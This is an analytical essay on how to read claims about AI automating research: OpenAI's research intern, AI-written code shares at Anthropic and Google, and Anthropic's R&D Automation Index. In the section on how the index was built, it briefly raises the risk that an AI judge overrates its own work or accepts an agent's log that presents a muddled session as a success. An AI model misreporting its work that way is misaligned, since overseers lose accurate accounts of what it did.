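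Beel and colleagues were impressed that each paper cost only $6 in model fees and took about 3.5 hours of human work, including a share of the time spent on the template. They estimated that an experienced researcher would need 10 to 20 hours and an undergraduate 20 to 40, so they called the system three to eleven times faster than a human. This is an impact claim, and it compares papers of equally low quality, which they likened to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate before a deadline. A laboratory has little use for such papers, however quickly they are produced, and Beel and colleagues concluded that tools of this kind had little practical value at the time. They also called the system a significant leap forward, because a few years earlier hardly any system could go from idea to manuscript. The first judgment is about impact and the second is about capability, and both seem right.

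The test may have been somewhat unfavorable to Sakana AI's system. Beel and colleagues used one small dataset, one template and OpenAI's GPT-4o, but Sakana AI had found that Claude Sonnet wrote the best papers.

*Nature* published a paper about The AI Scientist in March 2026. According to UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), the system can still do research only in computer science, though its developers expect the approach to work in other fields. Newer agents are far better at running experiments. Those that Kirgis and colleagues tested had little trouble with the engineering, but the agents' papers were still rejected. AI systems have improved much faster at the engineering part of a scientist's job than at deciding what to believe.

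### OpenAI's goal and its definition

OpenAI used a more modest title when it announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". These tasks can be ones that would take an experienced human up to a few days.

This is a claim about capability, and it is limited in three ways. Someone else has already turned a vague question into a well-defined task, a person steers the work, and the tasks take days, while a human research intern typically spends a whole summer on a project. The definition also doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, so "can carry out" could mean nine times in ten or one time in three.

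The company had announced the goal in an October 2025 livestream (OpenAI, 2025). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "quite capable" research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using significant computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the goal an "intern-level AI research assistant" and warned that the company might be "totally wrong". *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that Altman added in a summary on X that the company aimed to run its automated researchers on hundreds of thousands of chips.

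Pachocki's version included an impact condition, since the interns had to make the human researchers faster. The 2026 definition has no such condition, so a system could meet it without saving anyone time, for example if explaining the task and checking the result took researchers as long as doing the work themselves.

Gear Live (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. That is true, and it is a good reason to want an outside assessment. But OpenAI didn't invent an easier definition at the last minute. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Pachocki was already describing the intern as a system that could be given tasks "that would take a person a few days". He also said at the time that he wouldn't let such tools design a whole complex system.

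OpenAI hasn't dropped the impact claim either. It says its findings are consistent with a "broader impression" among many of its staff that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. The wording is almost the same as in the October 2025 condition, but OpenAI now presents the acceleration as an impression that its data don't contradict.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published an unusual amount of data with the announcement. Most of it describes how much its staff use agents, and only some of it is evidence of whether the agents can do an intern's work.

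| Measurement | Kind of evidence | Bearing on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Adoption (running time) | None by itself |
| Over $600 a day for the median researcher | Adoption (spending) | None by itself |
| More experiments per experimenter | Possible impact, mixed with the effect of more chips | Little |
| Fewer posts in a help channel | Adoption, with some local impact | Some, for short troubleshooting tasks |
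| Rising success rates | Capability in real use | Direct |
| Human intervention in over half of successful 4–8-hour tasks | Limits of independent capability | Direct, and compatible with "human direction" |

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. In *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Jungco (2026) calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday equals 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours a person works. A researcher can reach that total by running four agents for a little over six hours each. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the researchers worked, so use grew very quickly over the summer.

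An agent's running time is an input, like a person's hours at a desk. An agent that spends all night on an impossible plan, as Devin did with the hosting service, adds as much to the total as one that spends the night solving the problem. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast, the same work would count for half as many agent-workdays. OpenAI used the word "effort", but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, told *Fortune* readers that the agents produce more than three days of "research output" for every human day.

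By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference (the computing needed to run the models) a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these figures at the API prices that outside customers pay. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

Willison (2026) noticed that the median was close to zero in February and about $150 in early July, then jumped to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the jump could come from a higher price per token (the unit of text that models read and write) rather than more work.

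OpenAI's spending on agents shows that the company expects a benefit, but the benefit would have to be measured to show that the company is right. At list prices, $600 a day comes to $150,000 over 250 working days. That is as much as a salary, and a company that paid it would presumably expect a salary's worth of work. But OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and the researchers who start the agents don't pay at all. Instead, the company gives up other uses of the chips, such as running experiments or serving customers.

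**Experiments.** The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, even though OpenAI had just paused some of its training for two weeks. This is closer to a measure of impact, because it counts something researchers produce. But OpenAI points out that its computing power has also grown significantly since 2025, so part of the rise might have happened without agents, as in the invented laboratory that bought more chips. The number of experiments rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but many other things at OpenAI also increased over those months, so the correlation is weak evidence that Codex caused the rise.

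Experiments also differ in value. When agents make experiments easy to start, researchers will sensibly run some that previously seemed not worth the trouble, so doubling the number of experiments would less than double what researchers learn.

OpenAI found that the number of posts fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. Several teams noticed lower attendance at their troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them so that it could improve its systems instead.

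The decline in support questions is modest evidence, but it is some of the most informative in the announcement. A researcher who stops asking colleagues for help has probably found the answer somewhere else, and the people who used to answer can do other work. OpenAI also found that, to its knowledge, the questions hadn't moved to another support channel run by humans. They may have moved to private messages, or the infrastructure may break less often. Even if agents caused the whole decline, it concerns questions that a colleague could answer in a channel or in office hours, while the intern definition is about tasks that take several days.

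What matters most for the definition is whether agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a human and whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several levels of difficulty. In this analysis, agents succeeded unaided on 46% of tasks that would have taken a human two to four hours.

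These were real tasks from people who wanted the results, which is an advantage over a benchmark. But OpenAI left out every task whose outcome was uncertain, and such tasks are common in research. An agent has clearly succeeded when it repairs a crashing program, but when it concludes after two days that an idea isn't promising, nobody may know for months whether it was right. Researchers also choose what to delegate. They may have become better at picking suitable tasks, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the agents. The success rate could also hide some of the agents' improvement if researchers began picking harder tasks, and they probably did, since OpenAI found that they were delegating longer and higher-level ones.

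The tasks in the figures that OpenAI highlights are also shorter than those in its definition, taking a person at most a working day rather than a "few days". Suppose an agent completes a day's work unaided half the time, and the outcome of each day is independent of the others. It would then complete a three-day task unaided one time in eight. If a researcher checks and corrects the work every evening, the agent might complete most such tasks. This model is crude, since agents sometimes recover from their own mistakes, but it shows how much the definition depends on the words "under human direction".

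In over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the preceding six months, a person intervened at least once. This rules out a system that reliably completes a multi-day assignment on its own. OpenAI could still have a research intern, because people often intervene in human interns' work too.

For impact, the time that interventions take matters more than their number. One might be a single sentence ("use the other dataset") and another an hour of sorting out what the agent did overnight. A researcher who supervises four agents and has to do this for all of them may have less time for research than before.

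OpenAI also sorted the agents' work by type, using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks. Use grew in every category, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI measured these fractions in tokens, which somewhat understates planning, because a decision to abandon a project can take one line while the project's code takes thousands. Even so, the result fits OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

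The claim is therefore plausible as OpenAI defined it. The success rates support it, and so does METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, which is at least two working days. OpenAI could make a much stronger case by publishing the success rate on tasks of two to five days, with the uncertain outcomes included and the human time counted. The 3.1 agent-workdays and the $600 would not strengthen that case, because staff could reach both figures with agents that failed every task.

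OpenAI is cautious about inferring impact from its measurements, which it calls preliminary. It says the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these metrics, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. As agents take over the easier tasks, the ones that are hardest to automate will fill more of the researchers' time and limit progress, and computing power may become a tighter limit too. OpenAI also warns that the easiest quantities to count, such as the amount of code, are hard to interpret. People who quote the 3.1 as a productivity figure are claiming more than OpenAI did.

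### Noam Brown's choice

Two months before the announcement, at a machine learning conference in Seoul, a reporter from The Information asked Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, whether the company was making progress toward its automated intern. Brown answered that he would choose GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks.

Brown works for the company that sells the model, and he was giving an opinion rather than reporting a test. But he knows what interns at OpenAI do. An employer choosing between a person and a system wants to know which one to give the next task to, and Brown's answer addresses that question more directly than the running time of agents does.

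The headline that GPT-5.6 is "better at AI research than most human interns" turned Brown's claim about most tasks into a claim about most interns. If an intern's summer consists of 50 small tasks and one hard decision about what the results mean, the model could be the better choice for all 50 tasks and still do worse research than the intern. Brown might also prefer the model for reasons other than skill, such as getting answers in minutes and being able to use it at night.

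The reporter added that human internships at OpenAI were likely to be in short supply. That would affect employment, and it could happen without research getting faster. Laboratories also hire interns partly to decide whom to hire later. An intern who is slower than GPT-5.6 in July may be running a research project two years later, and a manager who compares the two task by task will overlook that.

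## What does "AI writes most of our code" measure?

Several AI companies publish the share of their code that AI writes. This number is easy to collect because software tools already record who changed each line, and it is short enough for a headline. It measures adoption, but companies rarely explain how they chose the numerator or denominator.

The numerator might be the suggestions that programmers accepted, the lines that a company's records attribute to an agent, or all the code that AI touched. The denominator might be merged code, all code (including throwaway scripts), or one team's or person's code.

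### One week's code, counted three ways

Suppose a team at the invented laboratory produces 2,500 lines of code in a week. It merges 1,000 of them into the shared codebase. The other 1,500 are throwaway scripts that draw graphs or rename files. The agent writes all of the scripts and half of the merged code. People type the other 500 merged lines, but for 375 of these they use an AI tool that completes words and points out mistakes.

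| | Written by the agent | Typed by a person with AI help | Typed without AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code | 500 | 375 | 125 | 1,000 |
| One-off scripts | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| All code | 2,000 | 375 | 125 | 2,500 |

The laboratory can now choose its percentage:

- The agent wrote 500 of the 1,000 merged lines, or 50%.
- The agent wrote 2,000 of all 2,500 lines, or 80%.
- AI touched 2,375 of all 2,500 lines, or 95%.

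The 50% is probably closest to what people mean when they ask who writes a company's code. The 80% has some merit in a research laboratory, where a script that tests an idea can matter more than a merged feature. But the team can raise it just by generating more scripts. With 4,500 lines of scripts instead of 1,500, the share would be 91%, with no change to the merged code. The 95% mostly shows that the team has its AI tools turned on.

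One engineer on the team might also have let the agent write everything she merged that week, and she could truthfully say that AI writes 100% of her code.

The share also depends on whether we count changes or lines. If the agent makes nine changes of ten lines each and a person makes one change of 910 lines, AI has written 90% of the changes and 9% of the lines.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known prediction about this percentage in March 2025. He said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

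In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a blog post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt traced what became of the forecast. In September 2025, when the six months were up, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. Journalists mostly reported that answer, but when Benioff asked whether it meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied "on many teams" and added that it was not uniform.

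Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was more careful that month. He told NPR that Claude Code wrote most of the code but declined to give a percentage, because "we're still working on the science" (Michigan Public, *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*, 2025).

Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across Anthropic at the time, and about 90% on a minority of teams. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if it included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts run only once, though this was hard to measure. He relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

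*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Cherny had written none of his own code for more than two months. He had submitted 22 proposed changes one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. He put Claude's share for the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%". An Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan a company-wide figure of 70% to 90%, and about 90% for the code of Claude Code itself. The company-wide range is wide, since the share Claude didn't write could be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

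The most precise figure came from Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of merged code, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. According to a footnote, this is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, and the company's leaders had publicly given a higher figure of 90% or more because they were including scripts and experimental code.

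According to the footnote, the 80% is conservative for two reasons. Anthropic's system for attributing lines misses some of Claude's work, and ordinary software, not a person, generated some of the lines that the system doesn't attribute to Claude. Suppose that out of 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 80, a person wrote ten and an ordinary program generated ten. Claude's share is 80% of all the lines, but 89% of the lines that either Claude or a person wrote.

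### Did the forecast come true?

The answer depends on what "the code" meant.

| Reading of "the code" | After six months (September 2025) | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All professional software | No | No sign of it in the industry figures |
| Merged lines across Anthropic | No, about 50% in October | More than 80% by May 2026 |
| Merged lines on some Anthropic teams | Probably | Yes, about 90% for Claude Code by January 2026 |
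| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Possibly | Yes, by the leaders' own estimate |

On the first reading, the forecast was badly wrong. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code. A study published in *Science* in January 2026 found that AI had written about 29% of the US Python functions it examined on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Even though that figure includes code that AI assisted with but did not generate, it is less than half of the forecast 90%.

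Greenblatt charitably took Amodei to be talking only about Anthropic and the code its engineers merge. On that reading, the forecast was still wrong, but by much less. Greenblatt expected the share to reach 90% nine to fifteen months after the prediction, rather than the three to six months Amodei had predicted. The official figure for the fourteenth month was "more than 80%", and since it undercounts, the true share may have been close to 90%. The share had been in the low single digits a few months before Amodei spoke, so he was right to predict a very steep rise, and a forecast of fifteen months would also have sounded bold.

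The forecast was also less certain than people remember. Greenblatt interprets it as roughly a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. Events with a 65% chance don't happen about one time in three, so this miss alone is weak evidence about Amodei's judgment. Greenblatt was more worried that Amodei hadn't admitted the miss. A forecast is very hard to prove wrong if the speaker can switch to "many teams" after the deadline. The twelve-month prediction was "essentially all" of the code, and the share of merged code in May 2026 was lower, at just over 80%, but Amodei had only said that it "may" happen.

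Amodei complained in September that people thought the prediction had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". If so, those critics also used a bad test, because they treated a claim about adoption as a claim about jobs. Engineers do much more than write code, so AI could write all of it without any engineer losing their job.

### Google's 25%, 50% and 75%

Google's reported shares of AI-generated code do not rise steadily. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported a share of 50% in June 2024. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reported that AI generated about a quarter of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by late 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

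Google's engineers hadn't given up half of their AI use over the summer. The June figure measured characters in the program where engineers edit their code, and it left out everything they copied and pasted. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, give a definition that includes most pasted text:

share = accepted / (accepted + typed + pasted),

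where "accepted" is the number of characters in AI suggestions that engineers accepted. Pastes count if they are shorter than 1,000 characters and don't replace a whole file.

AI's reported share for the same four weeks in March 2025 was 28.7% with pasted text in the denominator and 70.6% without it. So for every 100 characters engineers accepted from AI, they typed about 42 and pasted about 207. Pasted text made up roughly 59% of the total, so counting it more than halved AI's share.

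There are reasons both to exclude pasted text and to count it. Much of it is presumably old code that an engineer is moving from one place to another, and counting that as new work seems odd. But an engineer who reuses a colleague's function has produced code without typing it and without AI, and leaving that code out makes AI look more important than it is.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced his percentages without explaining how they were calculated. The 28.7% figure falls between the "more than a quarter" he gave in October 2024 and the roughly 30% he gave in June 2025, so the public figures from that period probably included pasted text.

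The descriptions of the numerator have also changed. In October 2024, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, Pichai described code "generated by AI, and then reviewed and accepted by engineers". In February 2026, Computer Weekly quoted Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet, as saying that "coding agents" wrote about 50% of the code. In a Google paper from 2026, AI has "created or drafted" more than 75% of the code, according to HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命*. This phrase is broader because a draft can still count as AI's even if an engineer rewrites most of it.

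These differences matter because the tools have changed too. In March 2025, the average suggestion that engineers accepted from Google's code completion added 62 characters, or about one line. The engineer had already decided where the line went and roughly what it should do. An agent can write a whole change across several files. Both count as code "written by AI", but the agent's change is much stronger evidence of what AI can do.

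AI's share of the code can also rise without any improvement in the model. Tabachnyk and colleagues describe a change that let the editor reuse earlier suggestions while an engineer kept typing, so that fewer arrived too late to be useful. Engineers accepted more suggestions, and AI's share of the code rose by 41% in relative terms, which would take a share of 20% to about 28%.

### Pichai's 10%

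Pichai himself has said that the share of code written with AI and the resulting increase in engineering speed are "two different things". On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025 (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*), he said that about 30% of Google's code used AI suggestions. He said the most important metric was how much AI had increased the company's "engineering velocity", which he put at 10%.

Pichai considered a 10% increase in velocity massive for a company with tens of thousands of engineers, and he was right. In a company of 30,000 engineers, it would be like getting the work of 3,000 more. He didn't explain in the interview how Google calculates velocity, so nobody outside the company can check the figure. But unlike the 30% figure, it at least measures how much difference AI makes.

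Google has not always distinguished the share of its code written by AI from productivity. In *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, McKenna (2024) mentions the complaint that technology companies spend heavily on AI without reporting any effect on productivity or savings. He then reports that Alphabet claimed big progress on both, and follows this with the 25% figure. When Ashkenazi gave the 50% figure in 2026, she introduced it with "We look at coding productivity".

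Tabachnyk and colleagues treat the share of code as a proxy and measure productivity separately. They studied Transform Code, a tool that edits code according to a short written instruction, by comparing about 36,000 developers who started using it during 2024 with 18,000 who didn't. They measured how many finished changes developers in each group submitted per month, before and after the first group adopted the tool. The extra rise among adopters is an estimate of the tool's effect, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The adopters submitted 17.5% more changes, but the time they spent actively coding each change, adjusted for its size, did not fall significantly.

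The 17.5% is roughly consistent with Pichai's 10%. Two thirds of the developers in the study adopted the tool, so the average gain across all of them would be about 12%. The study's estimate may still be too high. Tabachnyk and colleagues point out that the effect was largest in the first two months, perhaps because the tool was new, and that developers may have started using it just as they moved from planning a project to coding it.

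In October 2026 Pichai said on the Big Technology podcast that the share had become "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. This is the extreme case of the 95% rule from the invented laboratory. If AI touches everything, the share is always 100% and can't be used to tell a good year from a bad one. The share of lines that agents wrote would still be informative, though it too will become less useful as it approaches 100%.

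Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* gives the figures Pichai offered instead. In the four weeks after Google's engineers got Argon, the company's newest AI system, they submitted 30% more changes, and rollbacks, which remove changes that caused problems, fell by a third.

These are better measures than the share of code because they concern how much the engineers finish and whether it works. If rollbacks fell by a third while changes rose by 30%, rollbacks per change fell by almost half. But some bugs take longer than four weeks to appear. Mint also notes that the figures don't establish how much of the improvement came from AI. They don't update the 10% from 2025 either, because a count of changes is not the same as velocity. If agents divide their work into smaller pieces than people do, the count goes up without any more work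 getting done.

### What a high share does show

A high share of AI-written code among merged code is good evidence that engineers trust agents with routine implementation, which means turning a decision about what the software should do into working code. Anthropic's engineers need their training systems to run, so they would not merge mostly Claude-written code for long if it kept breaking those systems. The increase from a few percent to more than 80% in about fifteen months is also far too large for the gaps in Anthropic's attribution system to explain.

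Managers can raise the share by pressuring staff to use AI. According to TechSpot, Google ties the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases, and an Amazon engineer told NPR that management encouraged staff to use AI even where there was no good reason to. Greenblatt suspected that some of Anthropic's share came from employees using Claude as much as possible to learn how to get the most out of it. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. An engineer who merges bad code to please a manager will have to fix it later, so pressure distorts a share of merged code less than a count of how often people open the tool.

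The share is therefore also evidence of capability. It would be hard to explain how Claude wrote four fifths of a large production codebase if AI coding tools were only slightly better than autocomplete. The share also provides evidence that benchmarks don't, because the code has to fit into a system shaped by thousands of earlier decisions.

### Who decides what to build

AI could write all the code for a system that people designed. The share of code written by AI therefore doesn't measure how much of the design work AI does.

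Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the best available measurement of how people and AI divide the decisions in coding. The study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and judged whether the person or Claude had made each one. It also sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

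Claude can write every line in a session while a person still decides most of what the code is for. Amodei's original forecast allowed for this. Simon Willison told NPR in 2025 that AI might well write a high percentage of code, but that the work would still need at least as many people as before, because an engineer's job is to "deliver systems that solve problems".

People made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 30%, so Claude did more than type code. In sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with about eight in sessions where the user kept control of execution.

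The percentages give every decision the same weight. Choosing between two ways of testing an idea counts as much as choosing to test it at all, though a person who made only the latter choice could reasonably claim to have directed the work. The sample also covers Claude Code's users in general, including lawyers and managers, rather than Anthropic's own researchers. The study leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which make up a substantial share of activity. Claude presumably makes more of the planning decisions in those sessions, so people's share across all use of Claude Code may be lower than 70%.

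Results depend heavily on what the user knows. When the model rated a user as a novice at the task, each instruction led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Anthropic could verify success, for instance from passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and 28–33% of sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge. These rates compare sessions with the same kind of work and similar value, so the gap doesn't simply reflect experts choosing different tasks. Claude could be writing nearly all the code for both groups, in which case its share of the code would not show this gap.

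### How good the code is

A line counts towards the share whether or not it is correct or well written, so Anthropic offers separate evidence on quality. In May 2026, a Claude model judged that Claude Code had succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic relies on staff opinion to assess whether other engineers can understand the code and build on it. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

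The first of these measurements is useful, but a session can look successful and still leave a bug that appears a month later. The sessions study has the same limitation, because it can't show whether anyone used the code afterward.

Measures that follow the code for longer, such as Google's rollbacks, are harder to game. According to HeadTopics, Google has also measured how many AI-written lines remain unchanged after 14 days. In a blind test with 29,000 developers, a model trained on Google's internal code did 16.8% better by this measure than the company's general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bad code can also remain unchanged because nobody runs it, but engineers tend to fix or delete bad code in programs they use every day.

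Human code is an imperfect standard too. Anthropic reviewed the bugs behind past incidents on its website and found that an automatic Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before they did any harm. A company that lets AI write most of its code could end up with better or worse code than before, and the share of code written by AI doesn't show which.

### How much faster the work goes

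AI writing 90% of the code would make engineers ten times as productive only if they did nothing but write code, spent no time on AI's part, and would have written all the same code without it. People often infer the tenfold gain from the 90% figure alone.

The first of these conditions is easy to put into numbers. If writing code takes a fraction c of an engineer's time, and AI takes over a fraction s of the writing at no cost in instructions or checking, the engineer works faster by a factor of

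1 / (1 − c × s).

If c = 0.2, the figure Cognition cited, and AI writes 80% of the code, the factor is 1.19, a gain of 19%. Even if writing code took half of an engineer's time, the factor would be only 1.67. For Google's 30% share in 2025, the formula with c = 0.2 gives a gain of 6%, not far from the 10% Pichai reported. The real gain could be smaller, because checking the code takes time, or larger, because AI also helps people find bugs and understand unfamiliar code.

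The last condition fails whenever people write more code because it has become easier to produce. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week. It gets an agent, keeps writing the same 1,000 lines by hand, and has the agent add 9,000 lines of dashboards and tests that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, but the original work takes as long as it used to. The added code may be useful, but it probably isn't worth nine times as much as the original work.

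For this reason, Greenblatt guessed in October 2025 that having AI write 90% of Anthropic's code would make its engineers less than twice as productive. A reader of his post objected that engineers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so such a small gain would mean their standards had dropped a lot. But code can be well written and pass review without being important. His guess concerned the models of that time, which did less testing and debugging than current agents do. Since then, Anthropic has reported that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure it calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

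The share of code written by AI can also make AI look less useful than it is. An agent that spends the night tracing a crash to one wrong character adds only one line to the AI-written total, though it may have saved an engineer two days of work.

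## What does it mean that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development?

AI's share of the code is weak evidence of who chose the work or made sure it succeeded. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced the R&D Automation Index. The index estimates how much of the company's AI R&D Claude performs, and is meant to cover more of the job than code share does. The headline result was that Claude "leads" 26% of the work.

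The post appeared in the same month as an essay in which Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean machine learning forum, explains that the two are connected because anyone who wants to slow AI development first needs a way to measure its speed. Anthropic hopes that other laboratories will publish similar figures.

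### The scale from AL0 to AL5

Anthropic took its scale from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates tasks from 0 to 5 by how much of the work AI does. Anthropic calls these ratings "automation levels" (AL).

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Looks things up or polishes a write-up now and then | Work much as before |
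| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
| AL5, autonomous | Completes the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

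Suppose a researcher wants to know whether filtering out low-quality web pages would improve a model. At AL3, she asks Claude to write the filter, reads what it removed, chooses a stricter setting, asks for a training run and interprets the result. At AL4, she asks Claude to find out whether filtering helps, tells it halfway through to use a larger sample, and approves its report. At AL5, Claude notices by itself that the data are poor, builds and tests the filter, and uses it in the next training run.

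"Leads" is therefore a somewhat generous word for AL4, because the person still chooses the task and can reject the result. An employee may do most of the work on a project, but few people would say she was leading it if her manager assigned it, corrected her along the way and had to approve the result.

Anthropic's version of AL5 seems stricter than Epoch's. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at AL5 would identify a problem, decide what work it requires, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Epoch allows "little or no" human involvement, and many of the tasks on its list don't include finding the problem. A score of zero at AL5 therefore may not rule out Claude finishing some small jobs alone.

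### How Anthropic made the index

Anthropic examined internal work records, including messages on Slack (a workplace chat program) and other documents. These cover much more of the job than a code repository does, because people discuss plans and argue about results in them. But they cover only work that somebody wrote down. A researcher may drop a bad idea without recording the decision, while agents log nearly everything they do, so the records could overstate Claude's share of the work. They could also understate it, because people may not mention routine jobs that they gave to Claude.

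The index rates R&D tasks separately, so the result depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Suppose a team wants its model to refuse fewer harmless requests. Claude collects examples, writes the code, runs the training and analyses the results, and then a person decides whether to use the new model. The AL4 share is 80% if these steps count as five tasks, but probably zero if they count as one, because a person made the important decision and the whole task would likely be rated AL3.

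Mint and Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, both describe the result as a share of Anthropic's R&D "work", without explaining how much each task counts. The choice of weights can change the figure a great deal. Suppose ten tasks each used to take people ten hours, and Claude now leads four of them with two hours of human supervision each. Claude leads 40% of the tasks, and also 40% of the work if each task is weighted by the hours it used to take. But people now spend 60 hours on the other six tasks and eight hours on supervision, so if tasks are weighted by the human hours they take now, Claude leads only about 12% of the work. With those weights, the index could fall as Claude improved and needed less supervision.

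Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Claude may overrate its own contribution, or believe an agent that describes a muddled session as a success in its log.

Even an unbiased judge could inflate the figure, because far more work is at AL3 than at AL4. Suppose Claude really led 20% of the work (AL4) and collaborated on 70% (AL3). If the judge misclassified one in ten tasks from each level as the other, it would put 18% + 7% = 25% of the work at AL4.

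The low figure for February is some evidence against errors that large. If half of Anthropic's work had been at AL3 then, the same error rate would have put about 5% at AL4 by mistake, but Anthropic reported less than 1%. So if the same judge rated both months, rating errors probably don't explain most of the rise. They could still explain part of it if more of the tasks in August were close to the boundary.

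According to Park, outside experts at a workshop looked for weaknesses in the proposed measurements. This tests the method but not the individual ratings. According to Park's summary, an outside check of the ratings would need a common method and validation of the judge by a third party or another company's model. A simple version would be to draw a random sample of tasks and have both the people who did the work and an independent evaluator rate them again without seeing Claude's ratings.

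Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor metrics like this one, and to give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. METR already studied the company from the inside between 12 August and 29 October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found researchers using Claude mainly as an assistant, and that development did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. These findings agree with the index on AL3 and AL5, but they don't test the 26% figure.

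### The figures for August

The share of measured work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, and none was at AL5. These appear to be the latest figures, although Anthropic says it will keep publishing them.

The rise is very steep, partly because AL4 has a threshold. If a researcher used to correct Claude eight times on a type of task and now corrects it twice, the task may jump from AL3 to AL4. When many tasks are close to the threshold, a modest improvement in Claude can move them all across it together.

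The tasks Claude doesn't yet lead are presumably the hardest to hand over, so extending the trend in a straight line on either an ordinary or a logarithmic graph would give a poor forecast. Claude's share grew at least 26-fold in six months, and at that rate it would pass 100% in about ten more weeks. If it instead kept gaining about 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% in about a year and a half.

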